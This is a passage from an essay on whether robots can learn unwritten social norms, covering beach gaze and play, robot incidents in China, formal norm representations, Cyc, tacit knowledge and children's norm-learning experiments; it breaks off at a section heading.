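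Near-nudity works on a beach partly because people control how they look at each other. The fullest study of this is *Trupuri de femei, priviri de bărbați*, the Romanian edition of a 1995 book on topless sunbathing by the French sociologist Jean-Claude Kaufmann. He and five interviewers questioned 300 people at the beach. Most were happy to talk but struggled with even the simplest questions. They laughed, fell silent or complained that they were on vacation. One woman couldn't see why anyone would study something so natural. Yet Kaufmann found an elaborate set of rules about who could undress, in which positions, and how others could look at them.

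He argues that people can't explain these rules because everyday life depends on not having to think about them. This is tacit knowledge, which people use reliably but do not, or cannot, put fully into words. A company that asked sunbathers how its robot should look at them would probably get the same laughter and silence.

The main rule is to see without appearing to see. *La Topless* (Livingston, 2009) quotes Kaufmann's description of the men on French beaches, whose eyes show no particular interest but pass quickly and attentively over the women around them. Pointedly turning away could be as awkward as staring, since it would show a woman that someone had noticed her. Kaufmann also observes, in a passage reproduced in *Sur la sociologie du corps* (Joffrin, 2003), that the fewer bare breasts there are on a beach, the more people's eyes fix on them.

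Kaufmann's interviewees thought that only women with "beautiful" breasts, meaning small and firm ones, should go topless. A robot that learned where to look by copying other beachgoers could also learn their unkind ranking of bodies.

### When the eyes are cameras

A programmer can easily make a robot with a movable head imitate the glance by preventing it from facing anyone for more than half a second unless the two are talking. But people on beaches also worry about being photographed. A beach monitor in Paris told reporters that he constantly had to stop men from photographing women with their phones, according to International Business Times' *French Women Say Au Revoir To Topless Sunbathing*. InsideHook's *Are France's Nude Beaches Going Out of Style?* cites a survey in which 46% of women feared that someone would take nude photos of them without their consent or publish them online.

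Someone who glances at a sunbather keeps only a vague memory, but a robot takes a picture every time it looks. Schaible and colleagues' test robot found pedestrians with an image detector and updated its plans ten times a second. At that rate, a robot walking along 300 m of beach at 1 m per second would process 3,000 images, most of them showing people in swimwear. It needs these images to avoid stepping on anyone. It also has to track everyone nearby to follow the norm about distance, which conflicts with the norm against watching them.

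Engineers can reduce the conflict by having the robot extract people's positions from each image and delete the image immediately, or by using a laser scanner, which measures distances without taking photographs. But the sunbathers can't see what happens inside the machine, so they have to trust the manufacturer. The robot's movements may also mislead them, because it could turn its head away politely while a wide-angle camera in its chest keeps filming. Deleting every image would protect their privacy, but the robot would still seem to stare if it kept its face toward a sunbather. A designer therefore has to deal separately with where the robot seems to look and what data it keeps.

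Remote control makes this worse. If a 1X employee is steering Neo when its owner sends it to buy ice cream at the beach, a stranger can see the people there through the robot's cameras.

The looking rule has exceptions too. Swimmers want a lifeguard to watch them steadily, and they recognize the lifeguard by the uniform and high chair. A robot lifeguard could probably stare at the water without offending anyone, but it would have to go back to glancing when it turned to face the sand.

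### When a shove isn't a shove

*The Canderel Guide to Beach Watching*, a popular guide, notes that mature adults readily start splashing and fooling around near water. A woman who pushed a colleague down the office stairs could go to prison, but if she pushes him off a jetty in July, he may come up laughing and try to pull her in.

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson offered an explanation in the 1950s, after watching young monkeys play-fight at a zoo. They behaved almost as if they were fighting, so he reasoned that they must be exchanging some signal that meant "this is play." The signal creates what he called a frame, within which actions no longer have their usual meaning. A playful nip stands for a bite, but it doesn't express the hostility that a bite would. On a beach, the frame changes what people do in ways like these:

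| Action | Outside play | In play | A sign that the play is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoving someone toward the sea | An attack | An invitation to shove back | The person who was shoved walks off without a smile |
| Chasing a child | A threat | A game of tag | The child stops looking back and runs to a parent |
| "You throw like my grandmother" | An insult | A sign of friendship | The thrower goes quiet |
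| Grabbing a hat | Theft | The start of a game of catch | The owner holds out a hand and waits |

People usually signal that they are starting to play with a grin, an exaggerated creeping approach or a shout such as "Last one in buys lunch!" They show that they are still playing by holding back. A father chasing his four-year-old runs much slower than he could, lets her escape, and then has her chase him. A robot with a good camera could learn to recognize many of these signals, but it would have to keep checking for them because play can turn into a quarrel within seconds.

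Words are a poor guide to when play has ended. A girl who shrieks "Stop it!" between fits of laughter may be disappointed if her brother stops splashing her, but if she says the same words flatly, he should stop at once. A speech recognizer would produce the same text both times. A robot that takes part in the game should stop either way, because spoiling the fun is a much smaller mistake than frightening a child. The choice is less obvious for a robot that only watches. One of the screams it hears might come from someone who is drowning, but if it rushed over at every scream, families would soon switch it off.

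The frame also covers only the people who have joined in. Two boys can soak each other, but not the woman reading next to them. If their ball lands on her towel, she can throw it back without becoming a player. Objects can also be part of a game, such as two flip-flops used as goalposts or a line drawn in the sand with a heel to mark the edge of the field. A robot that didn't recognize the game would return the flip-flops to their owner and walk across the line. The children who built a sandcastle may jump on it whenever they like, but a stranger who tramples it is a vandal, even though it is worth nothing and will be gone by the next tide.

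### Rules that change during the game

Loading the official rules of beach soccer into a robot wouldn't help it much in a family game. The field shrinks as the tide comes in. Someone suggests that Grandpa's goals should count double, and nobody objects. When the youngest player picks up the ball and runs with it, everyone cheers, so she may now use her hands, but her teenage brother may not, and almost certainly the robot may not either. Players announce some of these changes and make others just by playing on, and a child may insist on a new rule within minutes.

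Players also have to judge how hard to try. An adult who beats a five-year-old 10-0, or who loses on purpose so obviously that the child notices, ruins the game without breaking any rules.

*Can Pepper the robot be a good playmate?* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which Yavuz Inal and colleagues at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology examined how people feel about a robot as a playmate. People and a Pepper robot threw balls of crumpled paper into a trash can, sometimes as teammates and sometimes as opponents. The researchers also varied who threw first. They wanted to know how these changes affected people's engagement, motivation, emotions and enjoyment.

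People enjoyed the game most when it started in the cooperative mode. But many found competing more exciting, especially if they threw first, because they felt more in control. Beating Pepper gave them a sense of mastery, and some admitted they particularly liked seeing it miss. They were most frustrated when Pepper was their opponent and went first, which some compared to playing against an "overworked printer with arms." Pepper moved stiffly, paused for a long time before each throw and seemed a little too eager to win.

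Pepper followed the rules of the game by throwing paper at a trash can, but its timing and apparent attitude annoyed people. The long pauses may be a weakness of this particular robot, which faster motors could fix. But a faster robot that never missed might be even less fun, given how much people enjoyed Pepper's misses. The university's account gives no figures for how large these differences were. The researchers decided beforehand what the game was, who was on which team and who started, so Pepper never had to notice that a game had begun or that its rules had changed.

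### A kick in Xinjiang

In June 2026, a humanoid robot in a blue clown wig kicked a boy in the stomach during a show at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, in northwestern China. The boy fell in pain but was not seriously hurt, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*, which cites *Shanghai Daily*. NDTV identifies the robot as a Unitree G1. The AI Incident Database's *Humanoid Robot Identified as Likely Unitree G1 Reportedly Kicked Boy* (2026) records that it was performing martial arts moves close to children without clear barriers.

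The boy's parents said that staff were controlling the robot, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet RT en Español. If they are right, the kick shows little about robots' judgment, because a person chose when to start the move. It does show what can go wrong when a machine performs a mock fight. Spectators at a martial arts show expect the kicks to be harmless, since a human performer watches the front row and pulls the kick if a child steps forward. The clown wig probably strengthened that expectation. But the G1 kicked at full stretch, and nobody stopped it.

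Three months earlier, a dancing humanoid in a shopping mall in Shaanxi province had hit a child in the face with its arm. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), the robot didn't detect the child and continued its routine.

Simple distance rules would probably have prevented both accidents. The G1 is only about 1.3 m tall, so it could hardly have reached the boy if it had started kicks only when everyone was at least 2 m away. That would be enough for a show, where the audience doesn't need to come close. The same rule wouldn't work for tag on the beach, because a robot that stopped whenever a child came within 2 m would be easy to catch and could never catch anyone.

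## What the five settings have in common, and why a written rulebook runs out

The other four settings pose much the same problem as a game of tag on the beach. A programmer could write down part of what the robot needs, but the rest depends on the people who happen to be there.

| Setting | Kind of rule | What it depends on | What a programmer could write down | What is left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
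| Restaurant | Who does what, and in what order | The stage of the meal and each person's role | The usual steps | When to approach, and what to do if a guest cries or proposes |
| Cinema | How loud to be | Who should hear, and what is happening on the screen | How loud a whisper has to be | Whether the message is worth whispering |
| Wedding | What to wear, and what other people's clothes mean | The couple, the other guests and the hosts' wishes | The dress code and its usual exceptions | Whether an outfit seems to compete with the bride's |
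| Funeral | The exact form of a ritual | The tradition, and how close each mourner was to the dead | Nearly the whole sequence | How to treat someone who breaks down |
| Beach | How close to come, where to look, how to play | How full the beach is, and who has joined the game | Distances | Whether a shove is part of the game |

The rules of a funeral are the easiest of the five sets to write down, even though people are least able to explain them, because a machine can store the form of a ritual without any reason for it. The rules of play are the hardest, because the players change them as they go. In every row, the part that written rules miss concerns what somebody wants, feels or intends.

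### Writing a norm as a number

A robot can only compare norms if they share a format. In their 2019 paper on norm competence, Malle and colleagues suggest writing each norm as D(A, C), where A is an action, C is a context and D is a number from 0 to 1. A value of 0 means the community prohibits the action, 0.5 means it leaves the choice open, and 1 means it prescribes the action. Putting milk in coffee at a café would get 0.5, standing in line might get 0.9, and talking during a film might get 0.1.

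They prefer this to an if-then statement, which is awkward for reasoning about duties. For example, standard logic counts an if-then statement as true whenever its condition is false, so "If this is a funeral, dancing is required" would be true in a supermarket, where no funeral is taking place.

The format can also include prevalence, the share of people who follow the norm. One proposal that Malle and colleagues mention treats prevalence as the uncertainty around D, so a robot might give a norm a D of 0.9, plus or minus 0.2. This seems a poor fit, because a robot could be quite certain that only half the guests obey a rule.

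Assigning a number to a whole norm doesn't define the vague phrases in it, such as "close to white" or "too near". *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) handles such phrases with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree. In its example, a distance of 2 m is "medium" to a degree of 0.7 and "low" to a degree of 0.5. A cream dress could likewise be white to a degree of 0.8, so the rule against white would apply fairly strongly but not fully.

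They tested their system on Nao, a small humanoid robot, in casual conversations. People enjoyed the conversations more and trusted the robot more when it used the system than when it had no explicit norms. But the robot without norms also never took the initiative, so the norms may not explain the whole difference.

### When two norms collide

Sometimes every available action breaks some norm. Malle and colleagues say the robot should then choose the least serious violation. The scale from 0 to 1 can't always identify it, because a community may fully prescribe both wearing a tie and saving a life, which puts both at 1. The robot therefore needs separate weights for how bad each violation would be.

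In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) gave a simulated cleaning robot four weighted norms: keeping the rooms clean (1), not talking to people while they are speaking (5), not getting damaged (200), and not letting a human get injured (40,000). The robot may suspend any norm, but it receives a penalty equal to the norm's weight for every time step the suspension lasts. Each step's penalty counts 99% as much as the one before, so the total penalty for never cleaning the floor again is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100.

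In one scenario, there is broken glass in one room and a person on the phone in the other. Ignoring the glass carries a penalty of more than 5,000 because the person might walk into it. Vacuuming it up carries a penalty of 200 because it would damage the robot. Interrupting the call and then leaving the glass carries a penalty of 103.96, less than 4 of which comes from the interruption. The robot interrupts, as a considerate person would. But then it leaves the glass on the floor for good, because its weights make damage to itself twice as bad as a floor that is never clean. A person might have pointed at the glass without speaking, but the robot's list of actions didn't include pointing.

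We can apply the same method to the cinema. Suppose a stranger starts coughing while eating popcorn, and the robot in the next seat can stay silent, whisper "Are you all right?" or shout for help. A whisper carries a penalty of 1, a shout 20, and letting someone choke 10,000. If the person is choking, asking first wastes a few seconds, which adds a penalty of 100, and the robot then has to shout anyway. These penalties are invented, as are the chances of choking below.

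| What the robot notices | Chance of choking | Stay silent | Whisper, then shout if needed | Shout at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single cough | 0.001% | **0.1** | 1.0 | 20 |
| A long coughing fit | 1% | 100 | **2.2** | 20 |
| No sound, hands at the throat | 90% | 9,000 | 109 | **20** |

The choice with the lowest expected penalty in each row, in bold, is also the sensible one. A choking person can't speak, so the robot should treat silence as a yes. Halving the penalty for letting someone choke wouldn't change any of the three choices. But if the robot put the chance of choking during a coughing fit at 20% instead of 1%, it would shout in the middle of the film. So the exact penalties matter less here than whether the robot can tell a cough from an emergency.

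### Rules that people can't put into words

People who say that manners can't be programmed may mean that nobody can state the rules, that nobody can list them all, or that nobody can apply them without judgment. People often use arguments for one of these claims to support another, although the evidence for each is very different.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, made the best-known argument that there are rules nobody can state. In the 1960s he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognize a friend's face among thousands, for instance, but can't say how.

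The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* illustrates this with a swimming instructor who points at a swimmer and tells a learner that this is a way to swim. The learner now knows a fact about how to swim, but may still be unable to do it. Some philosophers reply that the learner does not yet grasp the fact in a practical way. One of them, Carlotta Pavese, compares practical grasp to a computer program, which breaks a task down into steps that the system can already carry out. If Pavese is right, a robot with a good program would have something like the practical grasp that the learner lacks.

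The claim that nobody can state social rules is mostly wrong. The sunbathers Kaufmann interviewed could hardly explain how people look at each other on a beach, but he worked out many of the rules by watching and asking, and filled a book with them. Polanyi's example is also a weaker argument about machines now that software learns to recognize faces from examples, without anyone telling it how. Rules that people can't put into words are therefore hard to write by hand, but not necessarily hard for a machine to learn.

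The sociologist Harry Collins makes a more careful argument by dividing tacit knowledge into three kinds. People could state some of it but haven't, like the mourning customs that a family forgets to mention. Some is hard to state because it is in the body, like balancing on a bicycle, though engineers can build machines that balance. Collins calls the rest collective. Riding through traffic, for example, takes a sense of what other road users expect, which differs from city to city and keeps changing. Collins thinks people can acquire this only by taking part in a society.

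Language models are some evidence against that view, since they have learned much of this knowledge from text. But Collins' point about change still holds. A robot that learned a town's habits five years ago, from text or otherwise, may have some of them wrong today.

### Forty years of writing down common sense

Cyc is the largest attempt to write down common sense by hand. Douglas Lenat left a professorship at Stanford to start it in late 1984. His team wrote what everybody knows in a formal logical language, one statement at a time. Lenat (1995) mentions, for example, that people have to be awake to eat, and that you can usually see their noses but not their hearts. He notes that books leave such things out because stating them would confuse or insult the reader.

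The team went through random pieces of text to find out what writers leave unsaid. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a horse led into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know whose head it is because horses have heads and barns don't. The team then made each fact as general as possible. For instance, "Different horses don't share a leg" became a rule that different physical objects don't share parts.

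They also sorted the statements into about 10,000 named contexts, because the same statement can be true in one and false in another. This suits social norms well. Lenat and Marcus mention that standing up to cheer is good advice at a football game but not in a lecture.

By 2023 Cyc had taken 2,000 person-years. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) puts its size at about 30 million statements and its cost at $200 million, which works out to 15,000 statements per person-year. At that rate, a team could fill in the three million combinations of behavior, situation, role, relationship, audience and society estimated earlier in 200 person-years, for about $20 million. Fifty people could do it in four years. So the number of rules isn't what makes a rulebook impossible. Hiring 500 people to finish sooner might not work, though, because Lenat's company found that larger teams generally got less done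 in total.

Cyc also had some practical uses. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), it helped the Cleveland Clinic look for patients for clinical studies. In work for financial firms, it flagged a possible case of insider trading because an organizational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. Lenat spoke at the time of "the doneness of Cyc" and said that most of what was missing belonged to specialized fields.

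Few outsiders were as satisfied. Liu calls the project a failure because Lenat had predicted that Cyc would have enough knowledge to learn by itself from reading, and it never did. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, in *Logic, Math and AI*, calls it a "magnificent experiment" that showed logic wasn't enough. Even Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc's knowledge is often too narrow or shallow, and that Cyc is often too slow for conversation. But Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, argues that someone still has to achieve what Lenat attempted, even if Cyc itself won't replace language models.

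Cyc is also of limited use to a robot because it can reason about a funeral only after someone or something has described the funeral in Cyc's logical language, and a robot at the back of the chapel has only camera images and sound.

### Exceptions without end

Nobody has finished a list of exceptions to an ordinary rule. The computer scientist John McCarthy named this the qualification problem. In one of his examples, a rowing boat will get people across a river only if it has oars, the oars aren't broken, they fit the rowlocks, the boat doesn't leak, and so on.

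Social rules are like this too. A robot shouldn't talk during a film unless it is warning someone about a real danger, rather than one on the screen. At a sing-along screening, though, it may be rude to keep quiet. Simmons, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, ran into this problem with Valerie, a robot receptionist. When a colleague swore at Valerie, it failed to react appropriately. The team fixed this, but people kept typing swear words nobody had thought of.

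Cyc treats nearly every rule as defeasible, meaning it holds by default but allows exceptions. In Lenat and Marcus's example, teachers typically sit a lot, gym teachers are an exception, a particular gym teacher may be an exception to that exception, and even this may change while that teacher is recuperating. When two rules conflict, Cyc usually applies the more specific one. At a wedding, "this couple asked everyone to wear white" would override "guests don't wear white".

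Defaults make an endless list of exceptions much less of a problem, because the robot can act on the general rule until it learns of an exception. They don't help when two rules conflict and neither is more specific. Suppose a waiter shouldn't interrupt a marriage proposal but should tell guests if someone is towing their car. Neither rule is a special case of the other, so the robot has to go back to comparing how bad it would be to break each one. It also has to notice when it is dealing with an exception, which may be one it has never heard of.

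In *Studies in Ethnomethodology*, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel (1967) showed how much people leave unsaid and how annoyed they get with anyone who won't fill it in. He asked students to write down an ordinary conversation and, next to it, what the speakers had understood. One student had told his wife that their son Dana had put a penny in a parking meter that day "without being picked up". The explanation was about three times as long as the remark, and included that Dana was four, was on his way home from nursery school, and had always been too short to reach the meter before.

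Garfinkel also had 23 students insist that friends and relatives explain clear remarks. When one woman said she'd had a flat tire, the student asked what she meant. She was stunned for a moment and then called it a crazy question. A man who had asked a student "How are you?" turned red when the student asked whether he meant health, money or schoolwork. He replied that he was only trying to be polite and didn't give a damn.

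In another exercise, students behaved like boarders in their own homes for up to an hour, speaking formally and only when spoken to, according to Quality Research International's *Researching the Real World*. A robot that followed an etiquette book exactly would behave much like this, but families don't usually treat each other that way.

These exercises are anecdotes, since the students both caused the trouble and reported it, and Garfinkel picked typical excerpts. They support the idea that people demand shared understanding from each other, but they don't show that nobody could write it down, since the student with the parking meter wrote down some of it. They are also evidence against having a robot ask about every gap. Friends might tolerate more questions from a robot than from a person, but probably not 25 in one evening.

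Garfinkel's explanation was that every rule or agreement contains an unspoken "et cetera" clause. People who accept a rule also accept that it covers cases nobody has mentioned, in ways that will seem obvious to everyone when those cases arise. If an usher interrupts a film to ask loudly for the owner of a blue car, nobody thinks the usher has broken the rule about silence, or that the rule should have listed an exception for ushers.

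### Waiting for people who mean to get off

Some rules are short and have few exceptions but are still hard to program. Simmons gives the example of an elevator. Most people would say the rule is to let everyone out before getting in. A robot that took this literally would wait in the lobby until the doors closed if even one passenger was staying on for a higher floor. The actual rule is to wait for everyone who intends to get off at that floor. People can usually tell who that is from glances, expressions and posture.

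A programmer could avoid mentioning intentions by having the robot get in once nobody has moved toward the door for two seconds. That would usually work, but the robot would block a man at the back who is still picking up his suitcases and take the place of a woman who stepped out only to let him pass. More rules could cover these two cases, but each would depend on a guess about what somebody is about to do.

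Intentions matter in all five settings. A waiter needs to know whether a guest intends to keep eating, and a robot on the beach needs to know whether the owners of a towel are coming back.

Even a correct rule fails if the robot misreads the scene. At a competition in Edmonton in 2002, Simmons' team entered a robot that had to find the end of the registration line and wait its turn. A bug made it misjudge where the line ended, and it barged into the middle. The audience loved this, but they had come to watch robots, and people in an ordinary line might be less forgiving.

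The robot also has to work out what kind of occasion it is at. Malle and colleagues describe two ways of doing this. It could collect clues until one context is much more likely than the others, then switch on all the norms for that context. Or it could let each clue switch on its own norms, without identifying the context. For example, it would keep quiet if it saw someone giving a speech, and it would not touch a phone that belonged to someone else.

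A robot that had to choose one label for a restaurant meal after a funeral would have trouble, because the meal is both a restaurant visit and a gathering of mourners. A robot that reacted to clues could take an order and keep its voice down, but it might also treat the black clothes as a reason not to laugh when everyone is laughing at a story about the dead man. Malle and colleagues suggest that a robot can test its guess by watching people, so the laughter should make it reconsider.

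In 2019, some researchers thought it was beyond machines to recognize who was doing what, in what role and where. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, can now describe many such scenes. The models still have to infer what the people in those scenes intend.

### Rules for applying rules

Ryle argued that acting intelligently can't always mean consulting a rule first. People can consult rules badly, for instance by picking one that doesn't fit. If doing it well required another rule about picking rules, they would then need a rule about that one, and so on, and they would never get around to acting. Ludwig Wittgenstein compared a rule to a signpost, which can leave a walker in doubt about which way to go. A second sign explaining the first would also need interpreting.

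Philosophers have tried to stop this regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Carl Ginet, who pointed out that a person knows that turning the knob opens the door and uses that knowledge to leave a room without stopping to think about it. Jason Stanley similarly argued that automatic mechanisms apply what people know. *Problems with Intellectualism* objects that this doesn't adequately explain skillful action.

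The basic regress is harmless for a robot, because a processor carries out its instructions without looking up how to do so. The problem is that the chain of rules may end in a definition that doesn't fit the situation. Suppose the rule is not to lie down too close to strangers. "Too close" might mean less than 3 m unless the beach is crowded, and "crowded" might mean more than one person per 4 m². The robot can count people and measure the sand, so it will always get an answer. But somebody chose the cutoff for "crowded", and on some afternoons everyone on the beach except the robot will see that it is wrong.

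The encyclopedia also gives a newer version of the argument that is harder to dismiss. Using knowledge intelligently can mean choosing, from many maxims, the one that suits the situation. A robot waiter with 1,000 correct rules must still recognize when to apply the one about crying guests instead of the one about clearing plates. Its makers could add rules for choosing among them, but eventually some situation will require a choice that those rules don't cover.

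So a robot needs judgment to apply a rulebook well, and this is the best supported of the three claims. It doesn't follow that only humans can supply that judgment. A neural network trained on many examples might be able to tell a coughing fit from choking well enough without looking up a written rule.

### Too many checks

A robot could in principle check every action it plans against every norm it has, but Malle and colleagues warn that this could quickly lead to a "computational explosion". A computer can easily check one action against 1,000 norms. But if the robot plans ten steps ahead with ten options at each step, there are 10 billion possible sequences, and checking each one against 1,000 norms takes at least 10 trillion comparisons.

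Conflicts between norms make this worse. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's method, the robot can keep or suspend each norm at every step. Four norms give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, 20 give about a million, and 40 give about a trillion. Kasenberg and Scheutz say the method quickly becomes unworkable even for moderately sized sets of norms, and suggest first guessing which norms are likely to be relevant.

Malle and colleagues would have the robot check mainly what the setting prescribes, since there are fewer prescriptions than prohibitions. If its goal wasn't on that list, it could ask. This would save time, but the robot could still break a rule while doing something prescribed. For example, a waiter should serve the soup, but it is rude to reach across a guest's face to do it.

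Cyc's history suggests that engineers can get around much of the problem of slow reasoning. Lenat admitted that Cyc's general reasoning program had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row. Around 2013 his team turned it off, and nothing changed except that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster. By then specialized programs were doing the work, and Cyc had more than 1,100 of them by 2023. Speed is therefore probably the least fundamental of these difficulties.

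### The case for a smaller world

A robot that works in one place doesn't need the whole network of human norms, which Malle and Scheutz, in *Learning How to Behave*, call impossible to program in advance. Malle and colleagues suggest a nursing home, where designers could give the robot a list of the situations it is likely to meet and a few reliable signs of each. Some of the same researchers kept 20 norms per scene in their 2020 study. At that rate, a home with a dozen kinds of scene would need about 240 norms, which a small team could write and try out on the residents.

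This is a good argument for a robot with a narrow job, but life in a nursing home is more varied than it sounds. Residents eat together, watch films, dress up for a granddaughter's wedding and mourn their neighbors, and visiting children play in the corridor. All five settings turn up there in some form. Limiting the robot's task would help more than limiting where it works. Malle and colleagues also mention a robot that clears tables in a cafeteria, which would need to know little about how to behave at a wedding.

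Amanda Sharkey goes further. She sees some value in trying to build robots that behave ethically, but thinks it is more responsible to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence and an understanding of the people around them. That would rule out most of what makers of home robots promise. It might still allow the cafeteria robot, although that robot will also occasionally encounter someone who is crying.

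Malle and colleagues favor having designers build in a starting set of norms, which the robot then adds to through instruction, observation and asking for advice. Until it has learned enough, a robot in a nursing home has a simple rule for almost anything it doesn't understand, which is to leave the room and fetch a nurse. That rule doesn't work in most private homes, because they usually have no nurse.

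## How children learn the rules, and whether a robot could learn the same way

Children learn the unwritten rules of everyday life without a rulebook. Many toddlers will talk through a film or grab food from a stranger's plate, but by about age eight, most can behave properly at a wedding with a few reminders. If engineers knew how children learn this, a robot might be able to learn the judgment that programmers can't write down.

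In their 2019 paper, Malle and colleagues sort the evidence that a learner can use into four kinds, roughly as follows:

| Evidence | What it reveals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, such as a sign or "Don't point" | The rule, and often how strongly people insist on it | Most rules, because people seldom state them, and exactly when the rule applies |
| What other people do | How common a behavior is | Prohibitions, because someone who obeys one usually does nothing visible |
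| What a behavior costs people, and whom it helps | Whether people act from duty or because they like it | Anything that depends on wishes the learner can't guess |
| Approval and disapproval | Prohibitions, and how serious a violation is | Rules that everyone keeps, because hardly anyone gets praised for standing in line |

How common a behavior is doesn't show whether it is a norm, but Malle and colleagues point out two clues that help. One is that people follow a norm in much the same way. At an ice cream stand, they all wait in line similarly, but they eat their ice cream however they like. The other is that people follow a norm even when they would rather not. Everyone in the line would prefer to order immediately, so they must have some other reason to wait. A child who wants an ice cream feels that preference herself, but a robot would have to infer it, which no norm-learning algorithm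 could do in 2019.

People also express disapproval less often in societies where nearly everyone follows the norms, so a robot would get less of this feedback in the places where it would be most useful.

### Toddlers who correct a puppet

Young children enforce rules as well as follow them, which gives psychologists a way to find out what a child considers a rule. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught German children invented games and then had a puppet called Max play them wrong. In one version of a game called "daxing", an experimenter pushed a block across a board with a bat until it fell into a gutter. The experimenter also tipped the board so that the block slid in, but treated this as a mistake. Max then announced that he was going to dax, and tipped the board. In the control condition, the experimenter presented both actions as equally good,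 and Max only said that he would show the child something.

The 24 three-year-olds often objected to the mistake, with remarks such as "No! It does not go like this!", but rarely to the same movement in the control condition. The 24 two-year-olds also protested more at the mistake, but they mostly gave orders such as "Take the stick!", which might only express a preference.

In a further study, 48 other children all learned the game. Max then said either that he would play it or that he would rather do something else, such as build with the blocks. Both times he built with the blocks, and both age groups protested more when he had said he would play. In *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games* (Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues, 2009), the game belonged to one particular spot, and three-year-olds again corrected the puppet. So by the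 age of three, children can treat the same action as wrong inside a game and fine outside it. A robot would need a more advanced version of this skill to tell a playful shove from an attack.

Researchers disagree about how much the protests reveal. *Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) examines what the protests can and can't show about a child's understanding of norms. One problem is that Max said he would dax and then built a tower, so a child might correct the mismatch between his words and his actions without thinking that anyone ought to follow the rules of daxing. The three-year-olds' wording counts against this explanation, since "It does not go like this" refers to the game and not to Max's announcement, but the two-year-olds in that study never used such language.

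*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game aren't social norms. Someone who tips the board has broken a defining rule and so isn't daxing, whereas someone who laughs at a funeral has broken a norm but is still attending the funeral. The paper points to everyday play, where children negotiate norms that shift with the situation. It traces this skill to the first year of life, well before a child could follow a stated rule. If this is right, the puppet studies are a better guide to teaching a robot board games than to teaching it manners. Rakoczy and colleagues accept that games might be a special case.

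### A rule from a single action

Children also infer rules that nobody taught them. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) tested 96 three-year-olds in two experiments. In the second, an adult took junk out of a trash bag, laughed in surprise, and did something pointless with it, such as dragging a piece of bark toward herself with a hooked branch. The adult demonstrated this to some children, while others watched a stranger at the next table do the same thing, deliberately or by accident. Then a puppet moved the bark in a slightly different way.

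Each child had four chances to protest. On average, children protested 0.94 times after a demonstration, 0.81 times after a stranger's deliberate action, and 0.19 times after an accident. In the first experiment, in which the adult took the objects from her own bag, the averages were 1.56, 1.13 and 0.38. The difference between demonstrations and a stranger's deliberate actions wasn't significant in either experiment, so the children mainly needed to see that the adult had meant to do it, even if no one was teaching them.

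Even after a deliberate action with junk, children objected less than a quarter of the time. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that some were too shy to object. They counted remarks such as "Not like this!" as protest, but such remarks don't prove that a child had a general rule in mind. Each group had only 16 children.

A robot that learned this quickly would need very little data, but it would also learn many false rules. If it once saw its owner drop the car keys in the fruit bowl, it might conclude that keys belong there and tell visitors so. Children make similar mistakes, but adults usually correct them.

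### Copying steps that do nothing

Children often copy steps that achieve nothing, which psychologists call overimitation. Chimpanzees skipped such steps in several experiments. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried to get children to skip them too. They showed 63 children aged three to five how to get a toy dinosaur out of ordinary containers, including pointless steps such as tapping a jar with a feather, and praised the children for recognizing these steps as unnecessary. Then the experimenter took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent puzzle, again including a pointless step, and left the room.

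The children still tended to copy the pointless step. Depending on the puzzle, their odds of doing it were between 5 and 147 times as high as those of children who hadn't watched the adult. Many did it again when the experimenter pretended that the study was over and asked them to check quickly whether the turtles were back in place. Warning another group to do only what they had to do made no significant difference. But when the pointless step involved an object that didn't touch the one with the turtle inside, children did it no more often than those who hadn't watched the adult.

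Lyons and colleagues conclude that children take an adult's deliberate actions as information about how an object works. The result with the separate object fits this conclusion, since even babies expect that one object can't move another without touching it. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a rival account, in which children assume that everyone ought to perform the task the way the adult did. Overimitation would then be closely related to the ritual stance.

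Later experiments make it unlikely that children overimitate only because they misunderstand how things work. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) gave familiar objects to 94 children aged five to eight. There was little to misunderstand, but the children still overimitated often. Older children did so more, although they should be better at seeing which steps matter. The children copied a live adult more than a video, as a social explanation would predict, but they also copied more when the adult didn't make eye contact, which is harder to explain. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports that zoo visitors who saw an apparent stranger open a transparent puzzle box mostly copied the useless steps, even though the stranger had moved away and the visitors didn't know they were in an experiment. Both adults and children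 did this.

If children copy useless steps because they misunderstand how a box works, a robot with a good model of physics wouldn't make the same mistake. It would leave out every step that has no physical effect, including those that matter at a funeral. If children copy because they think something is the proper way to do it, the robot needs a similar assumption so that it keeps some steps even when it can calculate that they have no physical effect.

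A robot shouldn't copy everything, however. In one of Lyons and colleagues' puzzles, the adult turned a metal basket for no reason, sometimes using an awkward handle. Of the children who saw the awkward handle and copied the useless turn, 78% turned the basket in an easier way. Similarly, a robot behind a mourner with a bad knee should copy the bow but not the limp.

### Rules that someone can change

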